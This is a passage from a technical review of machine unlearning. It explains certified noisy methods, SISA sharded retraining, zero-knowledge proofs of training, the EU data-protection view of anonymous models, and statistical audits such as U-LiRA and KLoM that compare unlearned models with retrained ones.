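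To support such deletions, the model must store more about its data than an ordinarily trained model does. With 1,000 examples and a million possible positions, the usual threshold contains about 10 bits of information on the dataset. Radić and colleagues prove that a model needs on the order of 1,000 bits to support any 100 deletions. Several popular deletion methods for language models, including gradient ascent, use little beyond the original model and the forget set. They may work well in particular cases, but they can't guarantee deletion for every dataset unless the model has kept the necessary information.

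*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) does not need the assumptions about the loss. Its main method first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that the whole weight vector has length at most some number *C*₀. Two such vectors can't be more than 2*C*₀ apart, so the gap is bounded no matter how the developer trained the original model. The method then fine-tunes on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise after each step. Each step hides some of the gap, and the proof adds up these effects.

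| Method | Loss | Original training | Needed for a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded k-means | k-means only | Rounds averages and saves its steps | Saved steps, sometimes the retain set |
| Newton step | Convex, with a penalty on large weights | Adds a random term to the loss | Retain set |
| Gradient steps and noise | Convex and smooth | Reaches a set accuracy | Retain set |
| Stored summary | Convex | Saves summary statistics | Summary and forget set |
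| Noisy fine-tuning | Any | Any | Retain set |

### What the noise costs

The formula for σ doesn't contain the number of weights, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of that number. Noise of 0.097 per weight has a length of about 0.3 in a model with ten weights. In ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the length is about 320, although the gap the noise hides is still only 0.01.

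Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount needed. In one of Koloskova and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, with *C*₀ at 20, ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 194 per weight if the developer adds all the noise at once. Their method used 0.25 in each of 30 steps. But with 20,000 weights, the noise in a single step still had a length of about 35, more than the starting model's maximum length of 20. Accuracy fell almost to zero and recovered only when the researchers continued fine-tuning without noise.

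The model recovered faster than a new one could learn, so some useful information survived. It reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. But 50% is a low target for CIFAR-10, on which Jordan's ordinary classifiers averaged 94%. When the method started from a ResNet-18 already trained on public images and unlearned only in newly added final layers, it reached 85% accuracy about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

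In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the same kind of noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further training steps.

They argue that part of the problem is that the guarantee covers any two starting models, including one with random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning could turn the original model into an accurate unlearned model in far fewer steps than retraining takes. The guarantee implies that the same few steps would turn random weights into an almost equally accurate model, which would be a faster way to retrain. A method with such a broad guarantee therefore can't be both accurate and much faster than the best retraining procedure.

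To fix this, they bound only the distance between the original and the retrained model, which is usually much smaller than 2*C*₀, and add noise to one block of weights at a time. After they removed one CIFAR-10 class, their model had a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. The removal took less than a minute, while retraining took 46 minutes.

But this improvement depends on a measured distance, so the evidence combines a proof with an experiment, and the experiment is the weaker part. Dolgova and Stich estimated the distance from ten pairs of training runs with matching seeds and data order, and their guarantee assumes that the real distance is no larger than the estimate. Ten pairs are too few to support a failure probability as small as the certificate's δ, which is one in 100,000. If an eleventh pair came from the same process, there would be a one in eleven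 chance that its distance exceeded all the others.

A developer can avoid adding noise at deletion time by training with differential privacy from the start, which limits the effect of every example in advance. Deleting one person's example then requires no change to the model, but for *k* deleted examples, ε grows to *k* times its original value. Koloskova and colleagues trained a model this way on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

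Values of ε this large give a very weak guarantee. At ε = 10, one probability can already be 22,000 times the other. Regehr (2026) proves in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* that, for such losses, unlearning can be far more accurate than retraining when the forget set is large and ε is much larger than the number of weights. In a network with millions of weights, an ε that large would not meaningfully guarantee removal.

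A small ε doesn't guarantee a useful model either. A method that discarded the weights and returned pure noise would satisfy the definition perfectly if the reference procedure did the same. Koloskova and colleagues use a reference that also adds noise. The developer retrains on the retain set and then runs the same noisy fine-tuning as in unlearning. Their certificate shows that the unlearned model is hard to distinguish from this reference, which may differ a great deal from an ordinary retrained model.

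### Retraining only the affected part

Exact methods avoid noise by limiting how far each example's influence can spread. The best known is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*.

The developer splits the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each in isolation. The models classify a new image by voting. The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them one at a time during training, saving the weights before each addition. When someone asks to delete an example, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the weights saved just before its slice was added, and retrains only that model from there.

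For a single deletion, SISA with *S* shards of *R* slices each can be up to *S*(*R* + 1)/2 times faster than full retraining, or 510 times with 20 shards of 50 slices. The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. 39 random deletions hit about 17 of 20 shards on average. With 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Bourtoule and colleagues found SISA only 1.36 times faster than retraining.

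Accuracy falls because each model is trained on less data. The loss was under 2 percentage points on two simple datasets. On ImageNet, the share of photos with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss considerably. With ten shards of CIFAR-100, accuracy counting only the top prediction was then about 4 points lower.

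If the developer follows the procedure, the deleted example has no influence on the new weights. But those weights have the same distribution as retrained weights only if retraining is defined as keeping the original division of the data into shards. Suppose 20 shards hold 1,000 examples each and ten deletions all come from one shard. SISA leaves that shard with 990 examples, but a developer who divided the remaining data again would put about 999 or 1,000 in each. For a related reason, Neel and colleagues describe SISA's standard as weaker than their own. It requires only that retraining could have produced the model. Their method reshuffles the data after each deletion to keep the distribution right.

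They also point out that exact removal doesn't hide that a removal took place. Someone who has the model from before the deletion can compare it with the new one and may be able to infer whose data is missing. The usual definition of unlearning doesn't protect against this, because it covers only the final model.

SISA's guarantee covers the deleted data but not knowledge the model can also learn from other data. If one shard contains a chemistry manual and another contains a textbook with the same instructions, the developer can remove the manual perfectly and the combined model still gives the instructions. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem with full retraining, when their retrained language models completed passages that had been deleted from the training data.

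Certificates with noise have the same limit. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy needs no change to remove the influence of one example, but removing its knowledge of the whole topic could require large changes. Proof of data removal may be enough for a request to erase one person's record. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge must also show that a model can't learn it from the retain set.

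### Why weights alone cannot prove absence

A proof about a procedure is useful to an outsider only if they can check that the developer followed the procedure. Thudi and colleagues argue that inspecting the final weights can't show this because, as in the Lego comparison, training with a certain example and training without it can produce practically the same weights. A batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, the direction in which the whole batch pushes them, and another batch can supply almost the same gradient. A test based only on the weights therefore can't establish which dataset the developer used, so an auditor has to examine how the developer ran the algorithm.

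Their experiments confirm the premise on standard models and datasets, up to small numerical errors.

The argument rules out proof from the weights, but weights can still be evidence. Training may be able to reach the same weights with or without an example, yet be much more likely to reach them in one case than in the other. A likelihood ratio measures this difference, as with the single photo. The argument also doesn't undermine certified unlearning, because its guarantee is about an algorithm. It is a more serious problem for methods justified only by how close the final weights are to retrained ones.

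Several researchers have replied that such coincidences between batches are rare. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) describes two earlier studies. Baluta and colleagues concluded that an exact match is unrealistic because small rounding errors grow during training. Suliman and colleagues found that attempts to match a training run using different data typically leave larger errors than harmless sources of randomness do.

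Dixit and colleagues themselves calculate how much of the space of possible examples has nearly the same gradient as a given example. Let τ be the largest difference that counts as a match and *d* the number of values that describe an example. Under mild conditions, the volume of matching examples shrinks at least as fast as

τ^((*d* − *r*)/2)

where *r* roughly counts the directions in which an example can change with little effect on the gradient. With *d* = 20 and *r* = 2, halving τ cuts this bound by a factor of 512. Images and texts have far more than 20 dimensions, so a randomly drawn example would almost never match.

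A dishonest developer wouldn't draw examples at random, and Dixit and colleagues accept that deliberate matches are feasible. They argue that the data would look unusual enough for statistical checks to detect. Their argument seems plausible for most examples, but not for duplicates. Two copies of the same photo have identical gradients and neither looks unusual, and large datasets contain many copies and near-copies.

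These replies also work only if the auditor can see which data the developer claims to have used at each step, so they are a better defence of detailed training records than of inspecting weights.

### Training records and cryptographic proofs

A training record of this kind contains the weights saved at regular intervals, the batches of data, and the settings of the training program. Thudi and colleagues describe a scheme called proof-of-learning, in which an auditor starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the recorded computation, and compares the result with the next set. The auditor accepts a small difference because hardware randomness can change the result slightly. If the developer trains with deterministic routines, the auditor could require every digit to match.

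Repeating the whole run takes as much computation as training, so an auditor may prefer to check a random sample of steps. Suppose training takes 64 passes through 50,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 25,000 steps. Each example is used in only 64 of those steps. An auditor who repeats 300 random steps has about a 54% chance of including at least one that used a given example, and needs to repeat more than 1,100 for a 95% chance. Catching the misuse of one example is therefore much harder than confirming that a run was broadly genuine.

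Records also expose the developer's data and weights to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on zero-knowledge proofs of training. The developer first publishes commitments, short codes that fix the contents of the dataset and the model without disclosing them. The developer then proves that the committed model came from running the stated training steps on the committed data.

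After a deletion request, the developer retrains and proves that the new model came from the new dataset. Wang and colleagues also want the proof to show that this dataset is the old one minus exactly the requested items. Their system can switch off whole examples, classes, or parts of examples, such as the pixels that show a face. The approach saves no training compute, because the developer still has to retrain and then produce the proof.

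Proof that a model came from retraining on the retain set would make much of the statistical comparison unnecessary, because the model would belong to the reference distribution however odd its outputs look. An auditor would no longer need to interpret a margin of 3 on a deleted photo, since even a very high margin could not have come from that copy of the photo.

The developer might still train several models and pick one to publish, and the choice could depend on the deleted data. Picking from 100 models can make any kind of outcome at most 100 times as likely, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.6. Wang and colleagues limit the developer's freedom by selecting the batches with publicly verifiable randomness.

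Duplicates are harder. If another person contributed the same photo, the proof will correctly show that the developer removed the first copy, but the second copy will still have the same effect on the model. Since the data are private, neither person may know about the other. Wang and colleagues have the developer compare the training effects of the remaining examples with those of the deleted one and flag any that are too similar. Flagging an example doesn't determine what the developer should do with it, because the second person hasn't asked for a deletion.

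A proof of training also covers only what the commitments cover. If the developer started from someone else's pretrained model, the proof can't rule out that the deleted text was in that model's training data. It also can't show that no other copy of the original model exists. Users would need a further proof linking the public model's answers to the commitment to know that the committed model produced them.

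### What European regulators ask for

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, addresses when a developer can claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so holds no personal data. This question is broader than the deletion of particular examples.

The Board told authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and rejected the idea that models are anonymous by nature. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant for the people in the training data: that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may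 therefore need stronger evidence than one that only a few employees can access. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant."

The opinion calls for evidence about both the procedure and the finished model. Authorities may look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used techniques such as differential privacy, and whether audits confirmed that the developer carried out these measures. They may also look at how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat its training data. The Board offers these as examples and doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests.

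None of this requires a match with a retrained model. A developer could prove that one customer's file no longer influences the weights and still fail the Board's test, because the model might reveal details about thousands of other customers. It might also reveal the first customer's details if they appear in a news article in the retain set. A model that never memorised anything personal could pass without any unlearning.

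The developer has to supply the evidence. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. If the developer processed the data unlawfully, the authority can impose remedies such as ordering it to delete part or all of the dataset, or the model itself.

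## Statistical tests on many unlearned and many retrained models

Most unlearning methods for deep networks come without a proof, so researchers test them experimentally. They train many original models and many retrained models, run the unlearning method on each original, and look for differences between the unlearned and retrained groups. The originals need different training seeds because a test that starts from a single original misses much of the variation between training runs.

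### Turning error rates into an estimate of ε

The experimenter first reduces each model to one number per forgotten example, usually the log-odds of the correct class, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that class. Log-odds spread out probabilities that crowd together near 100%, and over many models they tend to follow a bell curve more closely than the probabilities do. The margin in the earlier photo example can be read as log-odds, so a margin of 2 means a probability of 88%, 3 means 95%, and 5 means 99.3%.

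An attack is a rule for guessing which group a number came from, such as "unlearned if the margin is above 2.5." Let FPR be the share of retrained models that the rule calls unlearned, and FNR the share of unlearned models that it calls retrained. Rearranging the two inequalities that every test must obey gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR)  and  ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

The larger of the two values is the estimate of ε. With δ at 0, error rates of 0.1 each give ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Error rates of 0.4 each give ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, and random guessing, with error rates of 0.5 each, gives 0.

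The estimate of ε depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the unlearned models' margins on the photo have mean 3 and the retrained models' margins have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A cut at 2.5 makes both error rates about 31% and gives an ε of 0.8. A cut at 4 misses 84% of the unlearned models but gives a higher estimate. About 15.9% of unlearned models lie above 4, seven times the 2.3% of retrained models that do, so ε must be at least 1.9. This ratio keeps growing as the cut moves higher, so with δ at 0 no finite ε is large enough. With δ at 0.01, the far tail no longer counts, the best cut is near 4.8, and ε is about 2.3.

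Detecting some differences requires two cutoffs. If the unlearned models have the same mean as the retrained ones but a standard deviation of only 0.5, a single cutoff at the mean does no better than chance. A rule that labels every margin between 1 and 3 "unlearned" mislabels 68% of the retrained models but only 4.6% of the unlearned ones, so ε is again at least 1.9.

### What the number of models allows

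These calculations assume that the experimenter knows the error rates exactly. In practice, the experimenter estimates them from a limited number of models, which restricts how large an ε the experiment can support.

Suppose an attack classifies 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models without a single mistake. Its true error rates may still be above zero. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in 512 trials is (1 − *q*)^512, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/512, or 0.6%. The experimenter can therefore bound each error rate at 3/512 with 95% confidence. Putting this bound into the formula gives

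ln((1 − 3/512) / (3/512)) ≈ 5.1

Even a perfect result on 512 models of each kind can show only that ε is at least about 5.1. Doubling the number of models raises this limit by about 0.7, and showing that ε is at least 10 would take about 66,000 error-free trials with each kind of model. The same kind of limit appears in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), where a simple test that compared models in pairs could give a lower bound of at most about 10.2 with 200,000 test points. With ten runs, the lower bound was zero even if the test made no errors.

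Establishing a small difference also takes many models. If an attack's observed error rates are 0.4 on 100 models of each kind, the same kind of 95% bounds support an ε of about 0.08, far below the estimate of 0.4. With 1,000 models of each kind, the bounds support an ε of about 0.3.

Trying many cuts and keeping the best one also inflates the estimate of ε, because some cut will separate the sampled models well by luck. Choosing the cut on one set of models and measuring its error rates on another avoids this. An estimate made without this step, or without confidence limits, can exceed the true ε, so it is not a proven lower bound.

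### The NeurIPS competition

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2023 NeurIPS competition, in which teams had to remove people's photos from a ResNet-18 model that sorted faces into ten age groups. It ran on Kaggle from September to November and attracted 1,121 teams. The forget set held about 2% of the training photos, and no person had photos in both the forget set and the retain set.

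The organisers ran each team's submitted code 512 times on one original model. All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, which left less than a minute for each. The organisers then compared the results with 512 retrained models. They kept the attacks secret so that teams could not design methods to beat those specific attacks.

For each forgotten photo, the scoring program tried many rules with one or two cuts and kept the largest estimate of ε. If a rule perfectly separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones, the program set ε to infinity. If a rule made no errors of one kind but some of the other, the program discarded it, on the assumption that the zero was an accident of the sample size. Each additional 0.5 of ε halved the photo's points. The program averaged the points over all forgotten photos, then lowered the score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the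 retrained ones on the retain set or on test photos.

The score is an average over all the photos, while the ε in the definition covers the worst case. Suppose a method leaves 90 photos with an ε of 0.2 and ten with an ε of 5. Each of the ten earns only about a thousandth of its possible points, but the method still scores 90% of the maximum, even though an attacker could easily recognise the unlearned models from any one of those ten photos. Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring each method by its largest ε but decided against it because many methods had similar worst cases and differed mainly on the other photos.

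In their 2024 analysis, they repeated the evaluation with 1,024 models of each kind and usually computed each score 20 times to get a confidence interval. They compared three ways of supplying the models and also tried bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from a fixed pool. The table shows how many trained models each scheme requires for 20 scores.

| Scheme | Original models | Retrained models |
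|---|---|---|
| Full: new models for every score | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Reuse both groups, repeat only the unlearning | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Start all unlearning from one original | 1 | 1,024 |
| Bootstrapping from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The scheme with one original model, which the competition had used, underestimated the score of one leading method. That method added no noise, so its unlearned models probably stayed too close together to cover the range of retrained models. The other schemes gave similar scores and the same ranking of methods. Choosing the cuts on one set of models and testing them on another raised the methods' scores somewhat, so the original estimates of ε had been a little too high, but the ranking did not change.

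Several competition entries beat the five established methods in the comparison. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights in most layers before training again, and it lost more than any other entry when the score took accuracy into account. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the competitors had tuned their entries to this score, while the established methods may have been designed for other purposes.

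The analysis also tested a popular shortcut, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. Brief further training on the retain set did badly on both the accuracy gap and the forgetting score, with forget-set accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. But several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. An unlearned model can match the 85.6% by classifying different photos correctly, or the same photos correctly but with far too much confidence. Some photos had a high ε under all twelve methods, but the hardest photos differed between the two methods with the best forgetting scores.

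### U-LiRA: a separate test for each example

Many older studies used one attack rule for all examples, which works poorly because examples differ in difficulty. An easy photo might have an average margin of 6 in retrained models and 7 in unlearned ones, while a hard photo might have averages of 0 and 1. No single threshold would then separate retrained from unlearned models on both photos.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA, a strong membership inference attack, into U-LiRA, which fits a separate rule to each example. To test one photo, the attacker trains one group of models on datasets that include the photo and then unlearns it from them, and trains a second group that never sees it. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group's log-odds for the photo. Given a new model, the attacker measures its log-odds for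 the photo and uses the likelihood ratio of the two curves to guess whether the model unlearned the photo or never saw it. If unlearning is perfect, the guesses are right half the time.

Doing this separately for every photo would take too many training runs, so Hayes and colleagues reused the same models across photos. They trained 256 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on every model with 40 different forget sets of 200 images. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these to fit the bell curves, with 128 models per curve, and the other half as targets. The "never saw it" curves in this version come from models that unlearned other images, not from retrained models.

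Without any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best of the older attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the older attack fell below 55%, which could make the unlearning look nearly successful. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the older attack's. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be good enough to choose between methods even when it badly underestimates how much remains.

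They found the same problem in Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples plus 300 special ones containing random strings, invented private details or false answers, then tried to unlearn each special group in turn. When they unlearned by training further on the retained examples, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80% or higher except on the random strings. There it dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning, then rose again as unlearning continued, because the model had become worse at predicting the strings than a model that had never seen them.

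Some examples take longer to unlearn than others, so no single stopping point suits all of them. Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by ceasing to unlearn each string once its score had fallen to the level of models that never saw it. Many scores kept falling anyway, because unlearning the other strings lowered them too, and U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate. They also found damage outside the forget set, with one method making nearly 70% of the retained images they tested easier to identify as training data.

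*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also argues for testing each example separately. It adds that nearly all studies choose the examples to be forgotten at random, regardless of how strongly the model memorised them. A random forget set may contain few of the strongly memorised examples that are hardest to remove.

U-LiRA can still miss differences when the bell curves fit badly. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' scores form two separate peaks but have the same overall mean and spread as the scores of models trained without the example. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, while an attack that estimated the shape of the distribution directly reached nearly 80%. On one real image, the accuracies were 50.1% and 55.6%.

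### KLoM: comparing with retrained models directly

A more basic weakness is that U-LiRA can give a good score to a method that destroys the model. A model that answers at random behaves the same on forgotten and unseen photos, so U-LiRA is right only half the time, as it would be after perfect unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues observed something close to this with gradient ascent on CIFAR-10. Overly large updates brought U-LiRA's accuracy down to nearly 50%, but they also lowered the model's accuracy on held-out images by about 20%.

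Their alternative, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), compares unlearned models with retrained ones on the same photo. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. To compute it, the experimenter trains 100 retrained models, makes 100 unlearned models, and records every model's margin on the photo. The experimenter sorts the margins into 20 bins and calculates

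KLoM = Σ *r*ᵢ · ln(*r*ᵢ / *u*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the share of retrained models in bin *i* and *u*ᵢ is the share of unlearned models. The result is 0 if the shares match in every bin. The calculation replaces empty bins with a share of 0.00001, because otherwise one empty bin could make the score infinite. This limits the score to about 12. Georgiev and colleagues repeat the calculation for photos in the forget set, the retain set and a held-out set. Their definition allows other reference models that never saw the forget set, but they normally use ordinary retraining.

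For two bell curves there is an exact formula. If the retrained margins have mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ, and the unlearned margins have mean μᵤ and standard deviation σᵤ, the divergence is

ln(σᵤ / σᵣ) + (σᵣ² + (μᵣ − μᵤ)²) / (2σᵤ²) − ½

In the photo example, retrained margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If one unlearning method produces margins with mean 3 and the same spread, the divergence is 0 + (1 + 1)/2 − ½, or 0.5. If a second method produces margins with the right mean but half the spread, the divergence is −0.69 + 1/0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.81. The second method scores worse, although its average is right, because it rarely produces some margins that are common among retrained models. The original models, with mean 5, would score 4.5.

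A ten-class model that guesses at random gives the correct class a probability of 10%, so its margin is about −2.2. Even if the margins of such models had the same spread as those of retrained models, the divergence between the two would be about 8.8. This is why a ruined model can pass U-LiRA but fail KLoM.

In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues used a score of 6 as the limit for reasonable unlearning, but they called this threshold arbitrary. It does not carry over directly to the photo example, where doing nothing would score 4.5. Choosing a model by its forget-set score alone can also select a broken one. For one forget set, the gradient ascent settings with the lowest score on the forgotten images produced a model with 10.9% accuracy, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Scores on the retain set and on held-out images would show that such a model is broken.

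Chance and the choice of bins also affect the result. If 3% of retrained models fall in a bin that happens to contain no unlearned models, that bin alone adds 0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.00001), or 0.24. A second batch of retrained models would therefore not score exactly zero, so an unlearning method's score is best compared with that batch's score. Bins that are too wide can hide real differences. In the photo example, a single bin from 0 to 10 would hold nearly all the margins from both groups and hide the shift from 2 to 3.

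U-LiRA doesn't use bins, and it reports how often an attacker succeeds against individual models. KLoM requires about 100 unlearned models, compared with thousands for U-LiRA, and doesn't rely on bell curves. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) offers another option, kernel-based tests that compare two or three groups of models.

### Many guesses in each run

Sarmasarkar and colleagues get around the limit set by the number of models by having their auditor make many guesses about each model instead of one. The auditor takes a pool of candidate examples, adds a random half of them to the training data, trains a model, and then unlearns that half. It then uses the unlearned model's outputs to guess which candidates the model had trained on. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be right about half the time.

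To see why this supports much larger values of ε, suppose there are 20 candidates and the model trains on ten of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, so a random guess at all ten is almost never right. Two models that unlearned different selections must each be close to the same retrained model, so with δ at 0, the probability of any outcome can differ between them by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If the auditor identifies the exact selection in half of all runs, e^(2ε) must be at least about 185,000, so ε is at least 6.

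On CIFAR-100, the pool had 4,500 images, and the auditor guessed only on the 3,000 with the highest confidence. It learned from 50 rounds of training and unlearning, then guessed in ten new runs. The researchers also tested a small text model on characters' lines from Shakespeare's plays. The table gives lower bounds on ε at 95% confidence.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, forget set mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
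|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The proof for the Newton-style method assumes a convex loss, which these networks don't have. The audit therefore detected a certificate that didn't apply to the model.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the competition's because the auditor knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, which leaves less random variation to hide a difference. If two runs of a method give almost the same result, even a faint trace of the forget set can produce a very large ε when δ is 0. The figures are strong evidence that traces remain, but an ε of 80 does not mean the traces are large.

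### Why a failed attack sets no upper limit

The same audit gave a lower bound on ε of about zero for the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, which has a valid certificate, even at settings where the certificate allowed an ε of up to 100,000. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees or the attack is too weak to detect what remains, and the audit does not show which. On a simple convex problem, where theory and experiment should agree better, the audit gave a lower bound of about 2.5 where the certificate allowed ε = 10.

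Output tests can only give a lower bound on how much unlearned models differ from retrained ones. An output is calculated from the model, and a calculation can lose information about the model but cannot add any. The two groups of models therefore differ at least as much as their outputs do, and they may differ even if those outputs look the same.

Tests on one example at a time can even miss differences in the outputs. Suppose retrained models' margins on two similar photos rise and fall together, while unlearned models' margins on them vary independently. The margins on each photo could still have the same distribution in both groups, so testing each photo separately would find no difference, but testing both together could.

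Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, measured how often such blind spots occur when the right answer is known. They trained 502 models on two datasets, removing single examples by retraining without them. They then tested whether a membership inference attack could distinguish models that had never seen an example from models that had kept it. Every removal was genuine, so each miss was a failure of the test. The attack missed many removals at the permitted false positive rate. For 7.8% of the examples in one experiment, it succeeded only when it could examine 256 dimensions of the model's internal activity, beyond the 36 that determine its predictions.

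For those examples, an unlearning method that did nothing would have passed the first test. Luo and colleagues could not detect some other removals with any set of measurements they tried, possibly because the removed example had hardly influenced the model.

They also show that partial removal can look complete. Suppose someone asks for the removal of photos 1 and 2, and the tester checks that a score is high when both are gone and low when photos 3 and 4 are gone instead. A score that responds only to photo 1 passes this check, but it would also be high if the method removed photo 1 and left photo 2. To catch this, the tester has to include cases where only one of the two photos is missing.

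### Does the test cost more than retraining?

The obvious objection to all these tests is that they require too much compute. A developer uses unlearning to avoid one retraining run, but the test may require thousands. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that if every use of a method needed such a test, the method would be pointless.

The usual reply is that researchers can validate a method once and developers can then use it many times. Suppose a method takes a fifth as long as retraining, as in the competition. A test with 1,024 original models, 1,024 retrained models and 1,024 unlearning runs uses about as much compute as 2,250 training runs. Each later use of the method saves 0.8 of a training run, so the savings match the compute used by the test after about 2,800 deletion requests. For a KLoM test with 100 models of each kind, that takes about 275 requests. Testing on a small model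 and using the method on a large one would make the test's compute much smaller relative to the savings.

But this works only if results carry over to untested forget sets and datasets, and so far the evidence for that is mixed. Triantafillou and colleagues moved the competition's methods to a dataset of handwritten characters, adjusted to resemble the face dataset in size and structure. The method that reset 99% of the weights still did well, but they found no settings that worked for the winning entry in a small search. Georgiev and colleagues found most methods so sensitive to the forget set that they tuned the established ones separately for each forget set. In the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, gradient ascent was almost undetectable on Shakespeare but easy to detect on CIFAR-100.

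Luo and colleagues tested reuse on a deliberately simple task. Their training data pairs every colour with every shape exactly once, and a method must be able to remove any one pair while keeping the rest. Of the 20 approaches they compared, only retraining from scratch succeeded for every pair.

A single validation is therefore more convincing for a method with a proof, where the test mainly checks that the assumptions hold and the code is correct. For other methods, developers would need results on many kinds of forget set, including strongly memorised examples and groups of related ones. They would also need to test repeated unlearning, because most tests start from a freshly trained model, while a second deletion request starts from one that has already gone through unlearning. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tries to judge unlearning without retraining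 any models, which would reduce the computation needed.

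## Which retraining procedure sets the reference

KLoM and the NeurIPS competition both compare unlearned models with a group of retrained ones. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning doesn't specify how to train that group, so the evaluators had to choose a recipe. Different recipes give different reference distributions, so the same unlearned models can pass with one recipe and fail with another.

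### Choices the definition leaves open

Repeating the original recipe on the retain set is the obvious choice, but it can mean more than one procedure. Suppose a developer trained on 50,000 images for ten passes in batches of 128, which takes about 3,900 weight updates, and now has to remove 5,000 images. Ten passes through the remaining 45,000 take only about 3,500 updates. The developer can keep the number of passes and make fewer updates, or keep the number of updates and show the model each remaining image about 11 times. Both repeat the original recipe in some sense, but they give slightly different models.

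The training settings may depend on the forget set. Developers usually choose the learning rate and batch size by trying several values on the full dataset. If they reuse those values for retraining, a little information about the forget set passes into every retrained model. This hardly matters if the forget set is a few photos, but it could matter if it is a whole class. A shared pretrained model causes a similar problem if the forgotten data was used in pretraining.

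The right dataset for retraining depends on the purpose of the removal. If the goal is to remove a concept, Triantafillou and colleagues propose retraining the reference without any example of that concept, including examples outside the forget set. They concede that listing every such example may be impossible in practice.

Georgiev and colleagues respond to the ambiguity by loosening the definition. They argue that any distribution of useful models could serve as the reference, provided that it does not depend on the forget set. It could come from a different learning algorithm, or from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. The reasoning is sound because unlearned models that are indistinguishable from models made without the forget set reveal nothing about it, whatever method produced the reference models. But the developer must choose the reference before looking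 at the unlearned models, since otherwise the choice itself can depend on the forgotten data.

A true match with any one suitable reference is enough to establish removal, but a mismatch with one reference establishes much less, because the unlearned models might match another.

### Two-sample tests can reject honest retraining

An experiment in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* shows how misleading a mismatch can be. The researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten passes in batches of 128, with ten random images as the forget set. They then applied simplified versions of four unlearning methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the retain set. Pruning removes the units that respond most strongly to the forget set. The third method was SSD, and the fourth was random labels followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

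The researchers retrained the reference models with the original settings. They also tested two other groups of retrained models, neither of which was trained on the ten images. One group used batches of 256, and the other made five passes through the data instead of ten. Each change halves the number of weight updates.

They produced 5,000 models of each kind, represented each model by ten numbers, and split each kind into ten groups of 500, which let them run every test ten times.

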